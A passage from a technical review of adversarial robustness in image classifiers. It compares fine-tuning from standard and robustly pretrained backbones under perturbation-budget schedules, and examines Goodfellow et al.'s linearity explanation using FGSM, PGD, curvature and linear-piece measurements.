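| Epoch 0 | Epoch 0 (fixed budget) | 60.2% / 31.9% |
| Epoch 5 | Epoch 5 | 64.2% / 29.5% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 12 | 1.9% / 1.4% |
| Epoch 25 | Epoch 25 | 0.8% / 0.8% |
| Epoch 0 | Epoch 50 | 82.3% / 40.3% |
| Epoch 5 | Epoch 25 | 81.1% / 48.6% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 37 | 84.7% / 43.2% |
| Epoch 25 | Epoch 37 | 84.0% / 39.5% |

After 12 or 25 epochs of clean training, suddenly switching to the full budget destroyed what the network had learned, and it never recovered. Increasing the budget gradually from the same point worked well. The length of clean training matters too, because the network could still handle a sudden switch after five epochs. This is close to the experiment that was missing on MNIST. At least for this backbone and task, standard weights are a good starting point if the budget increases gradually.

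The order of the budgets matters as well as their average. Ngnawé and colleagues also tried drawing a new budget at random for each epoch, between zero and the target, so the average was half the target, the same as under their schedule. For CLIP ConvNeXt on Cars at 4/255, random budgets gave 8.1% clean and 3.9% robust accuracy, compared with 90.9% and 74.1% for the schedule. Large budgets early in training seem to cause the drop in accuracy.

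### Is robust pretraining necessary?

Earlier work had concluded that robust fine-tuning needs a robust backbone. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*TWINS*, 2023) compared random weights, standard ImageNet weights, and ImageNet weights from adversarial training at 4/255 as starting points for a ResNet-50. They trained each model for 60 epochs at a fixed 8/255 and tested it with a 10-step PGD attack.

| Start | Caltech-256 | CUB | Dogs |
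|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.0% / 31.8% | 12.4% / 3.7% | 7.3% / 3.6% |
| Standard | 64.7% / 39.9% | 53.3% / 19.7% | 42.0% / 13.3% |
| Robust | 75.9% / 48.4% | 65.7% / 26.6% | 60.1% / 19.8% |

In Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiments, the robust start was clearly best, but the standard start closed about half the gap in robust accuracy between the random and robust starts on Caltech, and 60% to 70% of it on Dogs and CUB. These results support a weaker claim than their statement that robust pretraining is "indispensable to downstream robustness". Standard weights were also far more useful than random ones on these tasks, contrary to what Shaeiri and colleagues' remark that standard starts are ineffective would suggest.

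The same table suggests that training settings account for part of the failures at a fixed budget. For a standard ResNet-50 on CUB at a fixed 8/255, Ngnawé and colleagues got 30.9% clean and 8.3% robust accuracy, less than half the robust accuracy in *TWINS*. Their schedule raised clean accuracy to 59.5% but robust accuracy to only 8.7%. The two groups used different optimisers and versions of the standard weights, and their attacks were not identical. Ngnawé and colleagues also limited each search for training settings to 30 minutes and chose settings by clean accuracy. A more thorough search might have prevented some of their fixed-budget failures.

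TWINS is a method for keeping what a robust backbone has learned. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales their internal signals using averages and spreads measured on the training data. TWINS trains two copies of the network that share their weights but not these statistics. One copy keeps the averages and spreads from robust pretraining, and the other measures new ones. Compared with plain robust fine-tuning, TWINS raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 23.47% to 26.73% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Averaged over five datasets, the gain was only 1.21 points.

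In a side experiment in the same work, Liu, Xu and colleagues took backbones adversarially trained at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and fine-tuned each on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. Plain robust fine-tuning gave robust accuracies of 24.76%, 25.79%, 23.47% and 27.71%, respectively. The 1/255 backbone did about as well as the 4/255 one, despite an eightfold increase in perturbation size between pretraining and fine-tuning. Slight robustness may therefore be enough to get most of the benefit. The comparison didn't include a standard-trained backbone, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training at 1/255 improves on standard training.

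Hua, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, made the strongest case for robust pretraining. They compared full fine-tuning with five cheaper methods that leave most of the backbone frozen:

- Adapters insert small trainable modules between the frozen layers.
- LoRA adds a small trainable correction to some of the weight matrices.
- Bias tuning changes only the constants that each layer adds to its output.
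- Prompt tuning adds trainable inputs to each layer.
- Linear probing trains only the new output layer.

All six methods used adversarial training at 8/255, with a grid search over learning rate and weight decay. The robust backbones had been through adversarial training on ImageNet at 4/255. The supplement to *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* gives these robust accuracies for ViT:

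| Method | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech, standard | Caltech, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.5% | 51.6% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| LoRA | 47.7% | 56.3% | 1.1% | 45.2% |
| Prompt tuning | 31.4% | 54.3% | 9.9% | 46.8% |
| Bias tuning | 31.2% | 52.9% | 16.1% | 47.2% |
| Adapters | 29.1% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 46.5% |
| Linear probing | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.5% | 48.2% |

Linear probing is almost a direct test of the features a backbone already has. If a small perturbation can completely change a frozen backbone's features, no output layer can undo the change. The near-zero scores therefore show, as expected, that standard features are not robust, but they are little evidence of whether training could make those features robust. Full fine-tuning tests that. On CIFAR-10, the standard ViT came within about a point of the robust one, but on Caltech it was eleven points behind.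 For Swin, the gaps were seven points on CIFAR-10 and fourteen on Caltech.

Robust pretraining looks necessary when most of the backbone stays frozen. With full fine-tuning it helps, but how much depends on the task.

Part of that advantage survives even when fine-tuning uses no adversarial examples. When Hua and colleagues fine-tuned robust backbones on clean images only, all the methods kept some robustness, and linear probing kept by far the most on Caltech. Full fine-tuning of Swin kept almost none. Full fine-tuning can evidently overwrite robust features quickly if the training doesn't reward them.

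The random output layer is a separate problem, even with a robust backbone. Hua and colleagues first trained only the output layer on adversarial examples, then fine-tuned the whole network. For a robust Swin, this raised robust accuracy from 49.13% to 55.42% on Caltech and from 24.79% to 45.57% on Dogs. Training the output layer on clean images instead gave 52.85% on Caltech, more than half of the gain. The first phase of Ngnawé and colleagues' schedule also trains the new output layer before any attack begins, which may be one reason the schedule helps, though they did not test this separately.

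Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned robust backbones, so their results allow a comparison between a robust start and a standard start that uses the schedule, at a target perturbation size of 4/255.

| Start and method | Aircraft | Caltech | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ConvNeXt, fixed budget | 78.3% / 62.0% | 85.2% / 67.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |
| Standard ConvNeXt, schedule | 78.4% / 38.0% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 88.9% / 57.7% |
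| CLIP ConvNeXt, schedule | 81.7% / 50.7% | 81.2% / 52.7% | 90.9% / 74.1% |

The schedule removed the gap in clean accuracy but left a gap in robust accuracy, which is very large on Aircraft. On Cars, however, the CLIP backbone, which had no adversarial training before fine-tuning, was more robust than the robustly pretrained ConvNeXt. This shows that robustness on a new task does not require robust pretraining. The reason for CLIP's advantage is less clear, because it was trained on vastly more images than the ConvNeXt.

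Hua and colleagues found that a CLIP ViT was a worse starting point than a standard ImageNet ViT, with only 5.3% robust accuracy on Caltech after full fine-tuning. They concluded that more pretraining data cannot replace robust pretraining. However, they had trained with a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255. Ngnawé and colleagues got a similar 7.3% from a CLIP ViT when they fixed the budget at 8/255, but 33.7% when they used the schedule to reach it. Fixing the budget had therefore made the CLIP weights look like a much worse starting point than they were.

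### A standard start on the same task

When the task stays the same, starting from standard-trained weights can work without a schedule for the perturbation budget. In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) fine-tuned fully trained standard networks with ten epochs of adversarial training on the same dataset. They used the full budget from the start, but the learning rate began low, rose over the first few epochs and then fell quickly. The low initial rate was meant to let the network adapt to adversarial images without forgetting what it had learned from clean ones.

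| Dataset and budget | Standard start, 10 epochs | Ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 88.2% / 51.7% | 87.3% / 45.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 68.2% / 23.3% | 62% / 20.5% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 69.5% / 43.0% | 68.0% / 45.0% |

The gains over ordinary adversarial training are probably smaller than they look. On CIFAR-10, the baseline is a slightly different network, and a newer method for adversarial training from random weights reached 50.96%, less than a percentage point below the result from standard weights. Jeddi and colleagues tested only with a 20-step PGD attack, so AutoAttack would probably lower their figures. Still, standard weights worked well enough in their tests that Shaeiri and colleagues' remark about standard starts, from the same year, cannot hold at ordinary budgets.

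Starting from standard-trained weights also saved time, though less than the tenfold saving that Jeddi and colleagues claim. On CIFAR-100, they report 486 minutes for fine-tuning and about 5,000 for ordinary adversarial training of the same network. Standard training took about 750 minutes, so anyone without a trained network would need around 1,240 minutes in total, a quarter of the time for ordinary adversarial training.

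Better standard weights also gave better robust networks. On ImageNet, Jeddi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a ResNet-50 whose standard training had used roughly a billion extra images. Robust accuracy rose from 43.0% to 50.5% and clean accuracy from 69.5% to 74.5%, although the adversarial training used only the ordinary ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, half a million extra images in standard training added about one point of robust accuracy. These gains suggest that robust training doesn't have to undo the weights standard training produces, since one would then expect more standard training to hurt.

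### What separates success from failure

The perturbation budget matters even in the ordinary range, and much more for some tasks than for others. In Ngnawé and colleagues' fixed-budget runs, doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy, averaged over the six backbones, from 65.4% to 50.4% on Caltech and from 25.7% to 4.7% on Cars. None of the fine-tuning studies used a training budget above 10/255, so they don't directly test the large budgets at which Shaeiri and colleagues saw adversarial training from standard weights fail.

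The problem can disappear when the backbone has already learned the task's classes. Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned Swin on ImageNette, ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet. With a fixed budget of 8/255, it reached 94.2% clean and 66.2% robust accuracy, and the schedule added only about three points to each. The output layer was random here too, so a random output layer alone does not make a fixed budget fail.

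The amount of data per class probably also matters. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, the standard ViT nearly matched the robust one. On Caltech, which has 57 per class in Hua and colleagues' split, the gap was eleven points. On Aircraft, which has 33 per class, fixed budgets failed with every backbone. But the classes also get harder to tell apart from CIFAR-10 to Caltech to Aircraft, so we can't tell from these studies how much of the effect comes from the number of images.

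Jeddi and colleagues succeeded with a sudden switch to adversarial training, which is the hardest result to reconcile with Ngnawé and colleagues' failures. Both groups took networks already trained on the task with clean images and moved straight to the full perturbation budget. This worked on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but Swin on Cars fell to 1.9% clean accuracy at half that budget. The learning rate is a plausible reason. Jeddi and colleagues began the adversarial phase with a very low rate, whereas a cosine schedule is still at around 85% of its peak at epoch 12 of 50. Large steps while the adversarial loss is high could destroy the features before the network adapts. Lowering the learning rate at the switch would test this explanation on Cars and show whether the budget has to rise slowly.

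The best starting point can also depend on the length of training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet, Bhagwatkar et al., 2025) ranked 40 backbones, five of them robust, on six small datasets at 4/255, training each with two losses, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. Robust backbones took the top three places with linear probing or 5 epochs of full fine-tuning. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a standard ConvNeXt fine-tuned with TRADES came first, and the best robust backbone came ninth.

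This ranking combines accuracy on clean images, on attacks in three norms and on corruptions such as blur and snow, so it measures more than robustness within the training budget and favors backbones with high clean accuracy. The winning ConvNeXt was also pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet than the robust backbones were. Still, it averaged about 66% across these tests, so adversarial training from standard weights at a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255 can clearly work in 50 epochs. TRADES may have helped, because its loss includes the ordinary loss on clean images, which lets the network start learning the task from them in the first epoch.

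Five epochs on the flower dataset used by Heuillet and colleagues also amount to only about five weight updates, because the dataset has 1,020 training pictures and the batch size was 1,042. That is too few for a standard backbone to become robust, whereas a robust backbone only has to stay robust. The longest fixed-budget run from a standard backbone on a new task was 60 epochs, in *TWINS*. None of these studies continued a failed run on Cars or Aircraft for several hundred epochs, with the learning-rate schedule stretched to match, to see whether the network would eventually catch up.

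## Why did Goodfellow et al. think ordinary networks are vulnerable?

Shaeiri and colleagues cited only the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues when they called robust weights "inherently different". That paper is mainly about why tiny perturbations fool ordinary classifiers, which is a different question. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these classifiers behave too much like linear functions of their inputs. For a truly linear model, one can also work out exactly how adversarial training changes the weights.

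*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had reported the problem in deep networks a year earlier, and it also showed that simple linear classifiers are about as easy to fool. Making a linear classifier get every MNIST training image wrong took a typical (root-mean-square) change of 0.062 per pixel, compared with 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. This suggests that the vulnerability does not depend on the complicated nonlinear functions that deep networks compute.

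### Many small changes add up

A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the score w·x. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the score becomes

$$w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x+w\cdot\delta$$

The attacker wants to make w·δ as large as possible without changing any input by more than ε. To do this, the attacker moves every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so δ = ε·sign(w). Each input then adds ε times its absolute weight, and the total shift is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, this is εmn.

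A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. If the mean absolute weight is 0.05 and ε is 8/255, the score shifts by 0.0314 × 0.05 × 3,072 ≈ 4.8, enough to move a logistic model from 92% confidence in the right answer to 92% confidence in the wrong one. If each input moved up or down by ε at random instead, and all the weights had size 0.05, the typical shift would be only about 0.09.

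If the average size of the weights stays the same, the shift grows with the number of inputs, even though the largest change to any single input does not. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to accidental steganography, which is hiding a message inside a picture. A linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when the picture contains much stronger signals. It therefore reacts to changes it should ignore, such as those too small for an 8-bit image file to record.

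### From linear models to deep networks

Many deep networks are built from nearly linear parts. A ReLU unit passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Designers chose such units to make networks easier to train. For the same reason, they tuned older sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the range where the sigmoid curve is almost straight. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that these choices leave deep networks too linear to resist an attack designed for a linear model.

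FGSM is that attack, and it worked on every kind of network they tried:

| Classifier | Data and ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 perturbation budget is not comparable with 8/255, because they rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5. They report that perturbing the ImageNet picture mentioned at the start changed GoogLeNet's classification from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

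They also plotted a maxout network's score for each digit as they perturbed an image of a 4 along the FGSM direction by varying ε. The scores were piecewise linear in ε, and the network kept misclassifying the image over a wide range of ε.

A third piece of evidence comes from images of pure noise. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, so a linear model should be confident even about meaningless inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 noise images to a maxout network trained on MNIST. On 98.35% of them, it gave some digit a probability above 50%, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression did this on 59.8%.

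All of this fits the linear explanation, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. FGSM can succeed whenever the gradient points in a roughly useful direction, even if the network is quite nonlinear within the perturbation budget, and the plot covers only one image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* does not directly measure how linear the networks are between a clean image and its attacked version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported that the two images usually lie in different linear pieces of the network.

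### The adversarial loss of a linear classifier

Logistic regression is the simplest case in which to see what adversarial training does. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let b be a constant that the model adds to its score. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the model is right, and the ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). The worst perturbation within the budget is δ = −ε·y·sign(w), which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ whatever the image. Substituting the lower margin gives the adversarial loss:

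$$\log\!\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b))\big)$$

FGSM finds this worst case exactly, so a stronger attack such as PGD cannot do better here. The formula printed in 2014 also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which would make the attack help the model whenever y is −1. This must be a mistake. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives the penalty without that factor. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for budgets in other norms too, the attack subtracts ε times a norm of the weights from the margin. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ, for example, that norm is the Euclidean length of w.

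The penalty resembles L1 weight decay, but weight decay adds its penalty, λ‖w‖₁, outside the logarithm, so it always pulls each weight towards zero with strength λ. In adversarial training, the pull is ε times the probability that the model gives to the wrong label after the attack. With ε = 0.25, the pull is 0.125 when that probability is 50%, and 0.0025 when it is 1%. The penalty fades once the model is confident enough to withstand the attack. If the model never becomes that confident, the penalty stays strong and makes the poor fit worse.

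Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar difference in maxout networks on MNIST. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but L1 decay on the first layer, even with a coefficient of 0.0025, left training stuck at more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients brought no benefit. They argue that weight decay overestimates the attacker's power, especially with several classes, because it treats every class score as if the attacker could perturb it separately, when a single perturbation has to work against all of them.

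### A worked example

The following example is made up for illustration and doesn't come from any of the papers. Suppose a picture has one strong input of size 1 and 100 weak inputs of size 0.1, all positive for one class and negative for the other, and b is zero. A model with every weight equal to 1 has a clean margin of 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11. Its absolute weights add up to 101, so an attack at ε = 0.2 lowers the margin by 0.2 × 101 = 20.2, to −9.2. A model that uses only the strong input has a clean margin of 1, which the same attack lowers to 0.8.

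| ε | Margin, every weight 1 | Margin, strong input only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | −9.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −110.2 | −0.2 |

A positive weight contributes its own size times (input size − ε) to the attacked margin, which gives three regimes:

- Below ε = 0.1, every input still helps, and the best model uses all of them.
- Between 0.1 and 1, each weak input does more harm than good, because the attacker can reverse its sign. The best model gives weight only to the strong input.
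- Above 1, the attacker can reverse the strong input as well. The best choice is to set every weight to zero, which makes the model a constant classifier with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

Feng and Paudice give a general rule for these regimes based on the robust margin, which is the largest margin that a weight vector of length 1 can guarantee on every training example after the worst attack. If the robust margin is positive, the data are robustly separable, meaning some linear model classifies every training example correctly under any attack within the budget. In this example, the robust margin is 1.41 without an attack, 0.8 at ε = 0.2, and negative when ε is above 1.

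The weights that achieve it change gradually as the attack size ε grows. Without an attack, the strong input gets ten times the weight of each weak one. At ε = 0.05 it gets 19 times as much, and from ε = 0.1 upwards the weak inputs get zero weight.

The third regime exists in linear regression too. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proves that all-zero weights minimise the adversarial loss exactly when

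$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{\|X^{\top}y\|}{\|y\|_1}$$

Here X holds the training inputs and y the targets, and the numerator uses the norm that limits the attack. For the numbers above, this threshold is again 1. It corresponds to the MNIST ceiling of 0.5, where a constant classifier is the best possible. The collapse at 0.4 is different because good weights exist at that budget.

The linear case also bears on whether the starting weights matter. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the adversarial loss of a linear model is convex, so it has no poor local minima. If the model with every weight equal to 1 is trained at ε = 0.2 by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, each step enlarges the strong weight and shrinks the weak ones, and the attacked margin is positive after about 60 steps. More generally, Feng and Paudice prove that on robustly separable data, adversarial training by gradient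 descent with any constant step size and from any starting weights converges to the direction with the largest robust margin. Standard training instead moves toward the direction with the largest clean margin.

So in a linear model, standard and robust weights differ, but adversarial training can still reach robust weights from standard ones. Progress may be very slow, though. Feng and Paudice show that for any budget and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the adversarial loss is still a fixed amount above its minimum after that many steps. A short run could therefore fail where a longer run from the same weights would succeed. If adversarial training of deep networks cannot reach robust weights from standard ones, the cause must be something that linear models lack.

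### Adversarial training of maxout networks

Goodfellow and colleagues then tried adversarial training on deep networks. Their loss gave equal weight to clean images and to FGSM images newly generated using the current network. At first they were mainly interested in clean accuracy, and adversarial training reduced a maxout network's clean test error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%.

This network still got some attacked training images wrong, so Goodfellow et al. enlarged its layers from 240 units to 1,600. They also used the error on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training, because the error on clean validation images had levelled off while the error on attacked ones was still changing. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a clean error of 1.14%. Adversarial training lowered this to 0.77% in four of five runs and 0.83% in the fifth.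 The average of 0.782% was the best published result for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, though it was statistically tied with an earlier 0.79%.

The fall in FGSM error from 89.4% to 17.9%, mentioned earlier, comes from these experiments, at ε = 0.25. Images made to fool the standard network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, and images made to fool the adversarially trained network fooled the standard one 40.9% of the time. When the adversarially trained network did misclassify an attacked image, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues add that this network's weights had become more localised and interpretable, which is probably the remark that Shaeiri and colleagues had in mind.

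The 17.9% is best read as a lower limit on the network's true error at this budget, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) shows that such tests can mislead. A network trained on FGSM images classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 86.2% to 88.7% of FGSM images, because FGSM uses the true label to build its perturbation and the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The maxout network shows no sign of this, since it did much worse on attacked images than on clean ones, but PGD might still have fooled it far more often than FGSM did.

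Training on PGD images later gave much better results. At the larger budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had an error of 4.4% under FGSM and 10.7% under the strongest PGD attack they list, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

### The explanations they rejected

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. These would be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet there would be one near every image, just as there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates this with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers but gets every rational number wrong. A number picked at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier passes any random test, although there are errors around every test point.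 It is hard to explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

Goodfellow and colleagues' plot of the scores along the FGSM direction is evidence against pockets, because the errors occurred across a continuous range of ε. They thought that the direction of the perturbation matters, not the exact location. Szegedy and colleagues' data also support this. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right, while perturbations of about 0.06 in the right direction reduced accuracy to zero. Linear classifiers provide stronger evidence, because they are vulnerable too, and the region that a linear classifier assigns to a class has flat sides and no holes, so it cannot contain pockets.

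Another idea was that classifiers are vulnerable because they learn only to tell classes apart, and that a model trained to represent the images themselves would recognise an altered one as odd. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that can also classify. Its error on MNIST was 0.88% on clean images and 97.5% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. They conclude that generative training is not enough by itself, but allow that some other form of it might help. They tested only one model, so the result may not hold for other generative models.

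They also considered whether the vulnerability comes from quirks of individual networks, which averaging many networks would cancel out. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST with different random seeds and averaged them. An attack on the whole ensemble at ε = 0.25 caused 91.1% error, no better than the 89.4% of the single network. Even an attack designed for only one of the twelve caused 87.9% error in the ensemble. These results show that the weakness does not depend on the random seed, but they are weak evidence about ensembles of very different models, because the twelve networks shared a design and a training set.

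### Why one attack fools many models

Szegedy and colleagues had found that an image altered to fool one network often fools others. They trained networks on separate halves of MNIST and scaled the perturbations up to a typical size of 0.1. Images made to fool one network then fooled a second network of a different size, trained on the same half, 98% of the time. The same images fooled a network trained on the other half 43% of the time, compared with 5.9% without the scaling. Random noise of the same size caused errors less than 3% of the time.

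Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the same adversarial example can fool different networks because networks trained on the same task end up resembling the same linear classifier. A perturbation aligned with that classifier's weights therefore raises the loss of all of them. Rare pockets of adversarial examples cannot easily explain this shared vulnerability, since different networks would need to have them in the same places.

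To test this, they generated adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to softmax regression and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is far from linear. When softmax regression and the maxout network both got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The thirty-point gap supports their account, but 54.3% is still high, since there are nine wrong digits to choose from. The RBF network also matched softmax regression's choice 53.6% of the time, which they take as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear. A simpler possibility is that some digits look alike, so any two classifiers would tend to confuse a 4 with a 9. They accept that their hypothesis does not explain all shared mistakes.

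### Hidden layers and nonlinear units

Goodfellow and colleagues claim that only models with a hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output, can learn to resist attacks. A linear score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it cannot stay flat around each training image and still differ between images. A network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function that does both, by the universal approximation theorem. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describe the same limit geometrically. The attacker can reach any point in a small box around each training image, and a more complicated boundary may be able to avoid all the boxes when a straight one cannot.

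The claim is too strong as a general statement. In the worked example, the linear model that uses only the strong input resists every budget below 1, so whether a linear model can be robust depends on the data. On MNIST, a hidden layer can do something a linear model can't, which is to round each pixel to black or white before the small changes add up.

Goodfellow et al.'s own evidence comes from perturbing the network's internal activations instead of its pixels. When they perturbed the last hidden layer during training, the network underfitted. Only a linear layer and the softmax follow that layer, which is too little to learn to resist the perturbations. They also stress that the universal approximation theorem guarantees only that a robust function exists, not that training will find it.

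Their other candidate for resistance was the RBF network. Each of its units responds strongly only to inputs near a stored template, and the response falls toward zero with distance. Under FGSM at ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a shallow RBF network got 55.4% of images wrong, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. It made no confident errors on pure noise. Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks resistant because of this drop in confidence. By robust accuracy, the usual measure today, the network would score 44.6%, well above the standard maxout network's 10.6% but far below the adversarially trained one.

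RBF units also generalise poorly, because they do not tolerate ordinary changes to an image. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with RBF and other quadratic units, but every one that was nonlinear enough to resist attacks had high training error. They inferred that models that are easy to optimise are also easy to perturb, and hoped that better optimisation methods would one day remove this trade-off. Their maxout results suggest that the trade-off is less strict. Maxout units are easy to train, yet they became much more resistant once the loss included attacked images, so a good part of the vulnerability came from the training objective.

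## Does the linear explanation hold up against its rivals?

The claim that networks are "too linear" can mean three things. A network might be exactly linear between an image and its adversarial version. It might only be close enough to linear that the gradient at the image predicts how much damage a perturbation will do. Or linearity might cause networks' vulnerability, so that a less linear network would be harder to fool.

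Measurements rule out exact linearity. The gradient predicts the damage from an adversarial perturbation only roughly in standard networks and much better in robust ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that linearity causes adversarial vulnerability.

### Counting the linear pieces

A ReLU network's output is a linear function of its input until some unit switches on or off, and then a new linear piece begins. Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* gives an algorithm for finding every switch along a straight line between two images. If a unit's incoming value is −1 at one end of the line and 3 at the other, it reaches zero a quarter of the way along. The algorithm finds all such points for the first layer, then treats each segment between them as a new line for the next layer, which gives an exact count of the pieces.

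They ran it on lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to FGSM versions of the same images. If the network were linear over that distance, each line would lie in one linear piece, but the lines crossed many. The lines to FGSM images also tended to cross more pieces than lines in random directions. In one comparison for standard networks, the median ratio of pieces crossed, FGSM to random, was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. So the excess is modest, and about a quarter of the lines had none.

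This refutes exact linearity, but Goodfellow and colleagues' argument would work just as well if the many pieces had nearly the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at each image with the gradients on the later pieces of the line, giving longer pieces more weight. The average error was over 250%, so the slope changes a lot along the line.

FGSM can still work under these conditions. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, a perturbation only has to point partly along the gradient, and two gradients can differ greatly in most pixels and still point partly in the same direction. A large error in the gradient is therefore stronger evidence against using it to estimate how much damage a perturbation does than against using it to choose a direction.

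### How well the gradient predicts the damage

Comparing FGSM with PGD also tests this. In a linear model with two classes, both find the same worst perturbation, so a large gap between them suggests that the network's scores are nonlinear within the budget. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) compares the two attacks on CIFAR-10 for a standard ResNet-18 and for the same network after 20 epochs of fine-tuning on adversarial images. The table gives accuracy at 4/255.

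| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

In the standard network, one step along the gradient leaves 38% of the images correctly classified, though nearly all of them have an adversarial version within the budget. In the fine-tuned network, one step lowers accuracy almost as much as twenty steps do.

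Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the error of the linear estimate directly. They took the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the true loss and the loss that the gradient predicts:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

The same wide network was trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, using different numbers of PGD steps in the training attack. Robust accuracy was measured with a much stronger attack.

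| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Order of magnitude of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.42% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 83.67% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 4 | 87.70% | 45.91% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.20% | 46.03% | 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.78% | 46.14% | 0.1 |

The networks trained with one or two attack steps had learned a loss surface so nonlinear that short gradient attacks miss adversarial examples, an effect called gradient masking. The networks that really resisted attack were close to linear within the perturbation budget.

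These measurements concern the loss, however, and Goodfellow and colleagues were mainly talking about the scores used to compute it. The loss can curve even when the scores are linear. In the earlier example, an attack moved a logistic model from 92% confidence in the right answer to 92% confidence in the wrong one. The attack changed the model's score by 4.8, and its loss rose from 0.09 to 2.49. The gradient at the clean image predicts a rise of only 0.40, so the linear estimate is off by 2.0 even though the loss is the only nonlinear part of the model. A curved loss in a standard network therefore doesn't prove that its scores are curved. The piece counts and the gap between FGSM and PGD are better evidence of curved scores.

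### Why robust networks are more linear near the data

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its gradient changes with the image. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so curvature at a single point is misleading, and they instead measured how much the gradient changed over a short distance. Averaged over 100 test images, the curvature of the standard network was large in a few directions and small in the rest. Adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduced this curvature. Sotoudeh and Thakur found the same tendency by counting linear pieces. For the same change in input, robust networks had up to five times fewer pieces.

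To see why curvature matters, suppose that the loss near an image is well described by its gradient and a quadratic term. Let c be the amount by which the loss can rise before the network changes its answer, g the gradient, and ν the largest curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that the shortest successful perturbation r, measured by its overall length, satisfies

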